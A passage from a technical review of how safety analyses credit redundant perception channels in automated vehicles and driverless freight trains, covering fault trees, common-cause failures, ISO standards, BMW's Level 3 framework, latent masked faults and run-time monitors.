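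The researchers estimated the probabilities from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. They considered a situation dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the following car was close enough to hit it within five seconds by accelerating at 2 m/s².

| Speed | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
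| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 19.9% |

The paper gives the total as 0.176 in one place, but that is the figure for the middle speed range. It bases its required error rates on 0.199. If severe collisions are limited to one in a million hours, the perception system can have at most one severe miss in about 200,000 hours.

The researchers ran PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings from the Lyft dataset and found three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. That is 12.1 missed frames per hour (the paper prints "per second"). Multiplying this rate by 0.199 gives about one collision every 25 minutes. The researchers chose an academic detector for illustration and expect real vehicles to do much better. The estimate also rests on only three misses, so the true average could be from about 0.6 to 8.8 misses in 1.4 hours, at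 95% confidence.

### Errors counted without their duration

The researchers acknowledge that their model treats every frame as a new situation. In their example, one gap of 500 frames counts the same as 100 gaps of five frames. This is a serious omission because *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* found that the length of gaps affects collisions much more than the detection rate does.

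Counting missed frames also makes the result depend on the frame rate. If the Lyft recordings had ten frames a second instead of five, the same three gaps would have contained about 34 missed frames, and the calculated time between collisions would have halved, although the car would have been no less safe. Counting gaps instead of frames gives a collision every 2.3 hours instead of every 25 minutes. A better model would count only gaps longer than the tracker and planner can tolerate in each situation. The researchers planned to add duration in future work.

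They considered duration for false detections, but only to justify leaving them out. On a motorway at 130 km/h, a false alarm has to cause emergency braking at 8 m/s² for about a second before a car less than 20 m behind hits the vehicle hard enough to cause severe injuries. Long false alarms occur, but they need not lead to such hard braking. The 19-second phantom object in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* would have required braking of at most 1.6 m/s².

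### Errors and dangerous situations may coincide

The model multiplies the error rate by the probability of a dangerous situation, which is correct only if the two are independent. Heavy spray, for example, can both hide the car ahead and make its driver brake. Suppose that half of all misses happen in spray, where 60% of situations are dangerous, and the other half happen in conditions where 19% are. The probability that a miss happens in a dangerous situation is then about 0.4 instead of the 0.2 used in the model, so the collision rate is about twice as high as calculated.

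The paper's definitions also lead it to discount twice for how often a vehicle is nearby. A miss counts as severe only if the real distance to the car ahead is below the safety distance, and most dangerous situations also require a nearby vehicle. If a vehicle is within the safety distance during half of all driving time, and every dangerous situation falls within that half, the right factor is again about 0.4. The two effects could also combine.

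However, this assumption has a limited effect, because the factor cannot exceed 1. If the error rate is correct, the actual collision rate is at most five times the calculated rate. In the stopped-car case, wrongly assuming that frames are independent can change the result more than 20,000-fold. Credit for harmless situations is therefore much less risky than credit for tracking, but it also lowers the calculated collision rate much less.

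The researchers found that the speed distribution changed considerably with each motorway recording they added, so even 150 hours did not represent German motorways adequately. The recordings also show human drivers, and an automated car that keeps a longer distance would get into fewer dangerous situations.

### Replaying real failures

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) deals with some of these problems for a robot arm that uses cameras to avoid hitting people. The software predicts where a person's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds and surrounds each with a safety region. A prediction fails if a joint ends up outside its region, and the failure is dangerous if the robot touches the person during a movement that the software had classified as safe. To estimate the number of dangerous failures per hour, the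 researchers multiplied the number of control cycles per hour by the probability that a prediction fails and by the probability that a failure is dangerous.

Consecutive test samples shared 49 of their 50 input poses, so the researchers did not treat them as independent. They measured how long failures typically lasted and reduced the sample size accordingly. A similar correction could matter for ISCaP. If its 1,479 uncrowded frames counted as only 148 independent ones, the upper bound on the miss rate would rise from 6.7% to 9.9%, and the probability of 14 misses would increase more than 60-fold. However, this would correct only the uncertainty in the miss rate, and the linking expression would still assume independence.

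To find out how often failures are dangerous, Thumm and colleagues replayed more than 430 real prediction failures at random positions around a simulated robot. Four of 265 billion placements were dangerous. They concluded with 99.999% confidence that the system would have at most one dangerous failure in about a million hours.

That confidence applies only to the simulated conditions, in which a person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. Random placement also assumes that failures are as likely beside the robot as several metres away, but the arm may hide part of a person close to it. All the test recordings used here showed the same person, and correcting for persistence does not account for body shapes and movements missing from the test. The researchers describe their result as necessary but not sufficient for their target safety level, partly because their system has only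 one channel.

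## Claiming credit for redundant channels in hazard analysis

Engineers usually use a fault tree to record the credit for a second or third channel. A fault tree is a diagram that traces one dangerous event back to the combinations of causes that can produce it. Safety standards determine how engineers may use the result.

### A fault tree with and without a shared cause

*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019) explains the elements of a fault tree. Basic events, such as a processor failure, are at the bottom, and gates connect them to the dangerous event at the top. An OR gate fails if any of its inputs fails, an AND gate fails only if all of them do, and a voting gate fails if at least a set number do. An analyst adds small probabilities at an OR gate and multiplies probabilities at an AND gate. The credit for redundancy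 comes from that multiplication, which is correct only if the inputs fail independently.

Suppose a car brakes if either its camera channel or its radar channel detects a stopped car. Each channel misses the stopped car in one approach in 1,000, and the program that combines their braking requests fails once in 10 million approaches. In the simplest fault tree, the top OR gate has two inputs, the program's failure and an AND gate that combines the two channels' misses.

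A more careful tree has a third branch for causes that disable both channels at once. The beta-factor model gives this branch a size. β is the share of a channel's failures that have such a common cause. If p is the probability that one channel fails and v the probability that the combining program fails, then

P(no braking) ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp + v

| Branch | Without a shared cause | With β = 5% |
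| --- | --- | --- |
| Both channels fail separately | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 |
| One cause disables both | Not in the tree | 0.00005 |
| Combining program fails | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Car does not brake | 0.0000011 | 0.000051 |

The third branch makes the dangerous event 46 times as likely and accounts for 98% of the total. Even a β of 5% may be optimistic for learned detectors, because β plays almost the same role as the correlation ρ in the earlier formula, and the camera and lidar detectors on nuScenes had a correlation of 16% even within 10 m.

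Engineers can estimate β for hardware from the failure records of similar parts, but a newly trained detector has no such record. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, mention the beta-factor model as an option and add that its parameters are hard to estimate from rare failures.

β also says nothing about what the shared cause is, so nobody can test for it or remove it. A tree with separate branches for fog, a late clock signal and a gap in the training data is more useful, even if some of the probabilities are rough. Ghadhab and colleagues use a gate for this purpose in which one trigger makes several other events fail. Their trees have up to 300 elements and show, for example, how the risk depends on which processors run the redundant software. Running all of it on one processor platform would defeat the purpose of the redundancy.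 But all their basic events are hardware failures, so a pedestrian whom every channel overlooks does not appear anywhere in the tree.

### What the standards allow

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. It assigns each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. Requirements below A need only normal quality management (QM). The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test whatever fulfils the requirement.

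*Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2011) allows engineers to split a requirement between redundant elements and develop each to a lower Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a method called ASIL decomposition.

| Original level | Permitted splits |
| --- | --- |
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |

The levels in each split add up to the original level if A through D count as 1 through 4. If each level stood for a tenfold reduction in the probability of failure, adding levels would amount to multiplying probabilities, so the scheme resembles an AND gate without numerical probabilities.

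Engineers may use decomposition only if the elements are "sufficiently independent" and each one fulfils the original requirement by itself. Otherwise every element keeps the original level. Two copies of the same software are generally not independent enough. The element that chooses between channels usually has to keep the original level too, which is why one design in Ghadhab and colleagues' study has three ASIL B paths but an ASIL D voter. Decomposition reduces the rigour required in development but leaves the limits on random hardware failures unchanged.

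Evidence of independence comes from an analysis of dependent failures, which looks for single causes that could make several elements fail. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the current edition, has an annex with a framework for finding them. Neither of the standard's two editions covers nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. A detector that runs exactly as trained and overlooks an overturned truck has not malfunctioned in the standard's usual sense. The standard also has no criterion for how much training data two "sufficiently independent" models may share. *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019) proposes ways to include the shortcomings of sensors and perception software in the analysis of dependent failures. ISO registered a project for a new edition of the standard in October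 2024.

A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It deals with "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits in performance. A single-point insufficiency can lead to hazardous behaviour on its own, while a multiple-point one does so only in combination with others. If the radar reliably covers for a camera that cannot see in glare, the camera's weakness is a multiple-point insufficiency. It can still lead to hazardous behaviour if one condition exposes the weaknesses of both sensors, so an analyst has to examine the sensors together as well as separately. The standard suggests deriving performance targets for components from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, but Werling and colleagues criticise it for remaining vague about how to do this.

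A third document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI components and has a chapter on architectural and development measures. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that engineers have already determined the AI component's permitted error rate, so they would have to claim any masking credit before applying the document. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) covers only errors caused by the limits of a machine-learning component and leaves hardware and platform faults to other analyses.

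*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) explains that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults. Because EN 50129 makes no allowance for errors that remain in a trained network, the paper turns to UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, which lets an analysis include such errors but sets no numerical targets for them. According to the National Academies, UL 4600 requires evidence and reasoning for every claim in a safety case. A developer who claims that two learned models fail independently would therefore need evidence for that claim, and would have to decide how much is enough.

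### BMW's framework for a Level 3 system

BMW used the framework by Werling and colleagues to develop and get approval for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, drivers may take their eyes off the road but must take over on request. The numbers in the framework's published examples are illustrative.

In the first example, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In a test with 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Since a sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters is not necessarily perfect, Werling and colleagues estimate each probability as

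p = (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

This gives about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two of them miss the pedestrian is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 0.000011

Engineers would need about 100,000 failure-free encounters to reach the same estimate by testing the car as a black box, so testing the sensors separately takes about a hundredth of the data.

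Suppose the sensors also share a blind spot that makes at least two of them miss the same pedestrian in one encounter in 10,000. The risk rises to about 0.00011, ten times the calculated figure. A test with 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of including no such case, so the engineers would probably get the same results and make the same calculation.

The three totals would not show a joint failure even if the test included one. If the second sensor's only miss happened in the same encounter as one of the third sensor's, the car failed to brake once in 1,000 encounters. The estimate for the whole system would then be 2/1,002, or about 0.002. The separate totals would still give 0.000011, about 180 times lower.

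In this first analysis, Werling and colleagues assume independence because the sensors work on different physical principles. The full framework drops this assumption and replaces the fault tree with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities influence which others. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and also makes the road slippery, so late detection and long braking distances tend to occur together. To calculate the risk, a computer generates many random situations. For each one, it draws the weather and other outside conditions, then draws the performance of every sensor under those conditions, and calculates whether the car would crash.

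For a sensor that misses an object completely, engineers can split the test data by the shared influence, such as rain. Suppose it rains in 10% of encounters, and each of three channels misses a pedestrian in 1% of encounters in rain but only 0.01% in dry weather. Each channel then misses 0.11% on average. Treating the misses as independent gives a probability of 0.0000036 that at least two channels miss the pedestrian. Calculating the probability separately for rain and dry weather, then combining the results, gives 0.00003, which is about eight times as high and comes almost entirely from rain. A designer can also avoid a shared influence. The sample product in the framework hands control back to the driver when it rains, which works as long as the car recognises the rain.

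To find out which influences matter, the engineers run experiments on a test track. In one example, which uses simulated data so the right answer is known, they vary the position and angle of a vehicle blocking part of the lane, the speed of the automated car, and the amount of rain. Changing one condition at a time in 100 runs identifies two influences. Testing all 16 combinations of the four conditions six times each (96 runs) also shows that the angle of the blocking vehicle matters and that its effect depends on speed. Werling and colleagues recommend keeping even a weak influence in the model if it affects several channels, since it can still raise the risk of a joint failure.

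The same scenario shows how a shared influence can dominate the risk. About once in 50 hours, a car ahead swerves around a vehicle stopped between two lanes, and the automated car has to brake. Keeping deaths from this scenario below one in a billion hours means the system can fail in at most one encounter in 2 million, so the engineers propose three separate channels with a two-out-of-three vote.

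In the first simulation, this scenario alone causes about one severe or fatal injury every 900,000 hours. Human drivers in the example cause one every 6.7 million hours across all scenarios. The rate is high mainly because at higher speeds all three channels detect the obstacle later and the car needs more distance to stop. A fault tree with three independent basic events would not have shown this. To reduce the risk, the engineers limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, instead of adding another sensor.

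The method finds only the influences that someone thought to test. If no one has identified a shared cause for outright misses, the calculation treats them as independent. The example also ignores errors in the lane estimate and in the car's own measured speed, although all three channels use both. BMW's framework calls for training the channels on separate datasets to reduce joint failures, but separate datasets did not reduce them for the small image classifiers described earlier.

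### Why the channels keep their integrity level

Werling and colleagues keep all three channels at ASIL B, the level of the requirement to avoid the partly blocking vehicle. A fault in one channel cannot stop the car from braking, but the channels could be developed to a lower level only if each fulfilled the original requirement by itself. A learned perception channel cannot do this because it will always miss some objects, however well it is made.

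The rule has a technical reason. A two-out-of-three vote can tolerate one failed channel. If the camera misses the vehicle because of its angle, that tolerance is used up, and a software fault in the radar channel is enough to prevent braking. Conventional software that meets its requirement except when it has a fault does not use up the tolerance in this way. The more often learned channels miss objects, the more likely it is that a software fault in another channel will prevent braking.

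In BMW's framework, engineers claim credit for redundancy when they estimate how often perception errors occur, but not when they set the rigour of development. Werling and colleagues would like a future standard to allow lower levels of rigour if engineers can calculate how software faults and perception errors interact. They acknowledge that everyone would first have to agree on the assumptions behind the calculation.

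### The freight-train obstacle detector

Gleirscher and colleagues claim far more credit for redundancy. They assess an obstacle detector for freight trains that run on open track at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board. The detector has three modules, each with two camera-based channels, one using conventional image processing and the other a neural network. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does. A voter then stops the train unless all three modules report a clear track. An obstacle therefore goes undetected only if all six channels miss it, but a false detection in any channel can stop the train.

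The assessment has five steps:

1. Draw a fault tree for one module, in which the top event is a report of a clear track when there is an obstacle.
2. Test each channel for kinds of obstacle that it never recognises. The analysts sort images into groups that the channel processes in equivalent ways. They then draw random obstacle images until every group has come up, and keep drawing long enough that an unrecognised group of a given frequency would probably have appeared too.
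3. Test whether the two channels in a module are independent.
4. Model the module's processing as a Markov chain and calculate how often it misses an obstacle.
5. Combine the three modules.

Published results suggested that each kind of channel would miss at least 2% of obstacles. The assessment assumes 4%, so both channels in a module miss an obstacle with probability 0.04², or 0.0016. The train meets an obstacle or has degraded camera data twice in 24 hours. One module would therefore miss an obstacle about once in 7,500 hours. (The paper gives a rate less than half as high, which does not follow from its inputs.) Three modules would all miss the same obstacle about once in 3 billion hours.

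Gleirscher and colleagues consider a target of one in 10 million hours acceptable because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. The calculated rate is almost 300 times better than this, and they conclude that such a detector could already be certified with cameras alone.

This margin depends almost entirely on independence. The following comparison with BMW's teaching example shows what happens if 1% of an average channel's misses affect all the channels at once:

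| | BMW's teaching example | Freight train |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Channels | Camera, lidar and radar | Six, all with cameras |
| Average miss probability of a channel | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| System misses, if independent | 0.000011 | 0.000000004 |
| System misses, if 1% are shared | 0.00003 | 0.0004 |
| Increase | 3 times | 100,000 times |

If 1% of a channel's misses were common to all six channels, the train would miss an obstacle about once in 30,000 hours, over 300 times as often as the target allows. To meet the target, the six channels may all miss no more than about one obstacle in 830,000, so no more than about one in 33,000 of a channel's misses may be common to all six.

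The case for independence is strongest for the hardware. The two channels in a module have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and no communication link between them. Fog, snow and sandstorms can still affect all the cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues expect the channels to detect this, because successive images in fog look identical and show no shapes, while snow or sand looks like random noise. At least one channel should then report a fault and stop the train. This is plausible for dense fog, but light fog that hides only distant obstacles would leave plenty of shapes in the image, and the train must detect obstacles far ahead to stop in time.

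For the software, the argument rests on the difference between conventional image processing and a neural network, and on the chi-squared test mentioned earlier. The test compares the pixels each channel relied on for its decision, not the obstacles each channel missed. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test might find them dependent because they work well. Detectors that rely on different pixels could still both miss a grey object on grey ballast. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be better evidence.

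The test also covers only the two channels within a module. For independence between modules, the assessment relies on different training and image-processing software, but separate development did not make the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment fail independently.

Step 2 could in principle reveal obstacles that every channel overlooks, but grouping the images does not remove the need for a large sample. The analysts would need about 2.5 million random obstacle images to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of an obstacle type that makes up one in 830,000 obstacles. These images would have to come from real operation in the right proportions, because drawing more images cannot reveal an obstacle type that is missing from the collection. The assessment describes the procedure but does not report results from running it on a real detector.

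Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar as a further improvement. This would probably strengthen the argument more than a fourth camera module would, because it would give the train at least some channels that do not depend on what a camera can see.

### Questions for a reviewer

Someone who has to assess a claim like these could ask the following questions.

1. **How large may the shared branch be before the system misses its target?** The analyst can calculate this even if nobody knows the true value of β. For the freight train the answer is about 0.003%, far below any overlap that researchers have measured between learned detectors. A claim with so little room for shared failures needs direct evidence about them.
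2. **On which occasions did the channels fail together?** The reviewer should ask for the result of every channel in every test encounter. Totals for each channel are not enough, as the example with 0, 1 and 2 misses shows.
3. **What do the channels have in common apart from their sensors?** They may share training recordings, labelling rules or a pretrained network. In the vehicle, they may all use the same clock, lane estimate or measured speed.
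4. **Which difficult conditions did the team test with all channels running?** Results should be separate for each condition. An average over mostly easy driving can make two channels look almost independent even if both fail in the same rain.
5. **Do the probabilities refer to the same occasion?** Two probabilities per encounter can be multiplied if the failures are independent. Multiplying two failure rates per hour gives no usable result until the analyst also specifies how long each failure lasts.
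6. **Does the calculation use the same defence twice?** If engineers measured a channel's misses after its tracker had already bridged short gaps, they cannot subtract those gaps again as credit for tracking.
7. **What happens to the claim when someone retrains a model?** A new version may miss fewer objects and still share more of its misses with the other channels. The team therefore has to measure joint failures again, even if the new model scores better on every test of its own.

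## Faults that working redundancy keeps out of sight

Redundancy calculations usually assume that every channel works when the vehicle needs it, but masking makes this hard to check. Suppose a car brakes if either its camera channel or its lidar channel detects an obstacle. Grit slowly scratches the camera's lens until the camera channel misses every vehicle ahead. The lidar channel still detects them, so the car brakes on time and its passengers notice nothing. But from then on, the car could hit any vehicle that the lidar channel misses.

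The camera now has a latent fault. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines this as a multiple-point fault that no safety mechanism detects and no driver perceives within a set time. A multiple-point fault does harm only in combination with another fault. ISO's guidelines on the ISO 26262 standard put faults that the driver perceives in a separate class. A driverless car has no driver to perceive them. Even a driver would find a masked fault hard to notice, because the car still behaves normally.

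### From p² to p

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a stopped car in one approach in 1,000, and they fail independently. Both miss it in one approach in a million. If the camera stops detecting stopped cars altogether, the system fails whenever the lidar does, which is one approach in 1,000, so the risk is 1,000 times the original. If the camera still detects 90% of stopped cars, the risk is one in 10,000, or 100 times the original.

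The average risk depends on how long the fault lasts. If the camera is out of action for a share f of driving time, the average probability of a miss is

(1 − f)p² + fp

The table assumes that a camera works for 10,000 hours on average before it fails in this way.

| Time until someone repairs the camera | Share of driving time on one channel | Average risk, compared with two working channels |
| --- | --- | --- |
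| 1 hour | 0.01% | 1.1 times |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 2 times |
| 100 hours | 1% | 11 times |
| 1,000 hours | 9% | 92 times |

The average risk doubles when f equals p, so failures must be detected sooner when the channels are more accurate. If each channel missed only one stopped car in 100,000, the risk would double after six minutes of unnoticed failure instead of ten hours.

Losing one channel raises the calculated risk by less when the safety case already allows for shared failures. If 5% of failures have a common cause, as assumed in the earlier fault tree, losing the camera raises the risk about 20-fold, because the probability of both channels failing was already higher than p².

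### Tests for hardware

For hardware, engineers limit f with periodic tests. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance, 2016) works through an example from electric power steering. A faulty driver chip could make the motor steer without a command. Software guards against this by comparing the motor's current with the commanded value and opening a relay to cut the power if they do not match. If the relay is stuck closed, the steering works as usual but the protection is gone. The car therefore tests the relay at every start, which the article assumes happens once an hour on average.

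The probability that the relay is broken when needed is then roughly

P(T) × (1 − Y) + P(t) × Y

where P(T) is the probability that it fails within the vehicle's lifetime T, P(t) the probability that it fails between two tests, and Y the share of relay faults that the test can find. Suppose the relay fails once in 10 million hours, the lifetime is 9,500 hours and Y is 90%. Without a test, the result is 0.00095. With hourly tests it is 0.000095, and nearly all of that comes from the tenth of faults that the test cannot find. Testing every minute would hardly change it.

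In the article's full example, combinations of two faults contribute only 0.02% of the probability of this hazard. So latent faults can be a minor problem in hardware, provided a good test exists.

*A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) makes the common simplifying assumption that only one fault is present at a time, on the grounds that the system will detect it before another occurs. A fault that stays hidden for months undermines this assumption.

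### Why a model has no self-test

Unlike a relay, which usually works when it is new, a learned model has weaknesses from the first day, and they appear only on some inputs. The formula for average risk still applies if f stands for the share of encounters that the model cannot handle. Suppose a camera model never recognises a new type of delivery vehicle that was missing from the test data and makes up 1% of the stopped vehicles in one city. The average risk there is 11 times as high as calculated until someone updates the model.

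The car can test a relay by switching it on and off, but it has no comparable test for whether a detector would recognise an overturned truck. Running stored images through the model at every start would confirm that the processor still computes the same outputs, but not that the model is correct on any other images. Ferreira and colleagues add that a learned model has no complete specification to test against and can be wrong with high confidence.

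Some sensor faults are also hard to find with a self-test. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* describes calibration faults, in which the software misplaces a sensor's data relative to the other sensors' data, although each sensor appears healthy. When an outside disturbance coincides with internal wear, the symptoms may look like ordinary clutter, and detectors designed for single faults may miss them.

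### Logging disagreements

Redundant channels can be checked against each other. Aslam and colleagues' monitor records the sensor data and the conflicting object lists whenever its models disagree about an object close enough to matter. Developers can use these recordings for retraining. In the scratched-lens example, the log would contain many vehicles that only the lidar detected.

However, a comparison reveals nothing when both channels miss the same object. The counts that Cao and colleagues published for a camera detector and a lidar detector show how often this happens:

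| Distance | Only one detector finds the object | Both miss it | Share of misses that a comparison reveals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 m | 23.9% | 5.2% | 82% |
| 10–30 m | 34.1% | 19.7% | 63% |
| 30–50 m | 34.6% | 35.2% | 50% |
| Over 50 m | 22.6% | 58.3% | 28% |

The last column counts objects that at least one detector missed. For bicycles at all distances, it would be 42%.

Shared misses are also the ones that redundancy does not mask, so the log is least informative about the most dangerous errors. Werling and colleagues give the example of stationary objects, which radar and lidar software both sometimes fail to separate from the background. If both miss the same object, a comparison of the two would show perfect agreement.

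Software can identify some shared misses afterwards by using later frames, as with the detection gaps mentioned earlier. If neither detector finds a parked car at 50 m, one of them often will by 10 m, and the software can then mark the earlier frames as misses by both.

### Checks against physics

A plausibility check compares a model's output with what is physically possible. If a car 30 m ahead appears at 24 m a tenth of a second later, it would have to be approaching at 60 m/s, so at least one of the positions is probably wrong. Such checks need no second channel and can reveal some errors that all channels share, such as when a car in the middle of a lane vanishes from every channel's object list.

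*A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* applies the idea to roadside sensors that watch traffic for automated vehicles. The method looks for faults that silently corrupt or delay the data. Monitoring each component may not reveal these faults, but they show up statistically in the plausibility measures.

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) proposes combining plausibility checks with minimal processing of data from a trusted sensor, as an alternative to fully redundant channels, which need far more computing power. It also questions whether developers can build channels that are very different but equally good, since the worst channel often determines how the whole system behaves.

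Plausibility checks miss many errors because the errors are physically plausible. If no channel ever detects a pedestrian, the road appears empty, which is plausible, so no check flags the error. A parked car that always appears 1 m too far to the left also passes every check.

### Measuring each channel before fusion

Developers can also test each channel separately against ground truth, so that no other channel hides its errors. For BMW's motorway system, Werling and colleagues recorded all sensor inputs and the true positions of objects during test-track experiments. When the software changes, engineers run the recordings through the new version and test each channel again without repeating the drives.

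Comparing the channels' results encounter by encounter reveals shared misses as well as separate ones. But the recordings contain only situations that someone staged or happened to meet. They also become outdated when the hardware changes, and Werling and colleagues consider data from older sensors insufficient for predicting how a new generation of sensors will perform.

### Run-time monitors

Other monitors use a detector's inputs or internal activations to infer when it is probably missing something. They do not rely on another channel, so in principle they can also report misses that the channels share. Recent results show that they are still far from reliable.

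*TRIM* monitors a lidar detector on nuScenes recordings. It should raise an alarm if the detector misses at least one road user in a corridor that extends 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side, which happened in 15% of the 6,019 test frames. The number of alarms per 1,000 frames follows from the published rates:

| Frames with a miss that raise an alarm | Frames without a miss that raise an alarm | Alarms per 1,000 frames | Share of alarms that are right |
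| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 24% | 279 | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 547 | 22% |
| 95% | 76% | 788 | 18% |

Random alarms would be right 15% of the time. A car that slowed down at every alarm could hardly drive, and the paper presents *TRIM* as a low-overhead additional signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism. *TRIM* may be more useful for choosing which recordings people should label. At the 50% setting, labelers would find about 1.8 times as many frames with misses as in a random sample of the same size.

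The detector's own confidence scores did worse than chance, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, which raises their highest score.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) warns of alarm fatigue. It fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% and then measures the share of people in the remaining images that the detector found. At that false-alarm rate, *TRIM* would recognise fewer than half of the frames with a miss.

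*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* compared monitors that predict misses from conditions such as weather and image contrast. It measured the errors a monitor catches (safety gain), the errors that remain (residual hazard), and the good outputs it rejects (availability cost). *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses the same three measures for camera-based aircraft landing.

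Judging by the published proportions, the test set seems to have contained only about 13 hazardous misses. A neural network caught 11 of them but raised false alarms in 77% of all frames. The paper's own monitor, which uses readable rules, raised false alarms in only 3% of frames but caught none of the misses. The paper concludes that this monitor can improve safety, but this test does not support that conclusion.

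Anomaly monitors check for inputs unlike the training data. In a car park, Aslam and colleagues' monitor flagged a person lying on the road, a posture missing from the training data, and the car made an emergency stop. When they retrained the model on the recording and repeated the scene, the model recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. Because the scene was the same, the test does not show whether the model would also recognise someone lying on a wet road at night. Ferreira and colleagues point out that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous.

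### Updates that remove the masking

Developers can use disagreement logs as training data. Having a lidar detector label the images for a camera model saves a lot of work, but the camera model then learns to treat whatever the lidar detector missed as background.

The counts from Cao and colleagues show the possible effect. In the extreme case, the camera model would learn to reproduce the lidar detector's output exactly:

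| | Before retraining | After retraining on lidar labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects the camera finds | 46.4% | 60.2% |
| Objects on which the detectors disagree | 31.0% | 0% |
| Objects both miss | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Pedestrians both miss | 37.1% | 50.8% |

The camera model would do better in its own tests and the log would be empty, but a car that brakes for an object in either list would miss more objects. A real model would not copy the labels this closely, so the effect should be smaller. But a fall in disagreements can mean either that the models have improved or that they have become more alike. Having people label the disputed objects avoids the problem for those objects, but not for objects that both detectors miss.

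Other updates expose errors that were already there. In the stopped-car example, shortening the tracker's limit from nine frames to three made eight-frame gaps dangerous. A new detector might introduce such gaps even though it finds more cars overall, and nobody objects while the tracker masks them. If another team shortens the limit a year later, neither team's test will catch the problem, because the detector has already passed its test for recall and the tracker will pass its test for false objects.

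Removing a sensor has a similar effect. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the lidar detector alone found 13.5% of the objects within 10 m. Removing the lidar would expose the camera's misses of those objects, which developers may never have tried to fix because they had caused no trouble.

A monitor can become outdated too. *TRIM* learned from the internal activations of one fixed detector, so developers would have to retrain and retest the monitor whenever they retrain the detector.

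### Safety cases and fleet statistics

For each type of masked error, a safety case can list the component that masks it and the limit of that protection, such as nine frames. Anyone who changes that component then knows which claims to check again. After retraining a detector, engineers also have to remeasure its gaps and shared misses.

Fleet data can reveal such faults only if they include what each channel detected. Werling and colleagues describe a team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which a car brings itself to a safe stop. The team can shut down operation in areas where these manoeuvres cluster unexpectedly, but a miss that the other channels outvote does not trigger one. Werling and colleagues also report that all parameters for BMW's system are within the expected range, but they do not name the parameters, so it is unclear whether these would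 reveal that a channel had become worse.

Suppose 1,000 cars each approach ten stopped cars a day, using the two channels from the start of this section. One of the 1,000 fails to brake about once in 100 days. If one car's camera stops detecting anything, the fleet's rate rises to about once in 50 days, and noticing the change in crash statistics would probably take more than a year. A log of each channel's detections would reveal the fault on the first day, because that camera would miss all ten stopped cars, while a working camera misses one in 100 days.
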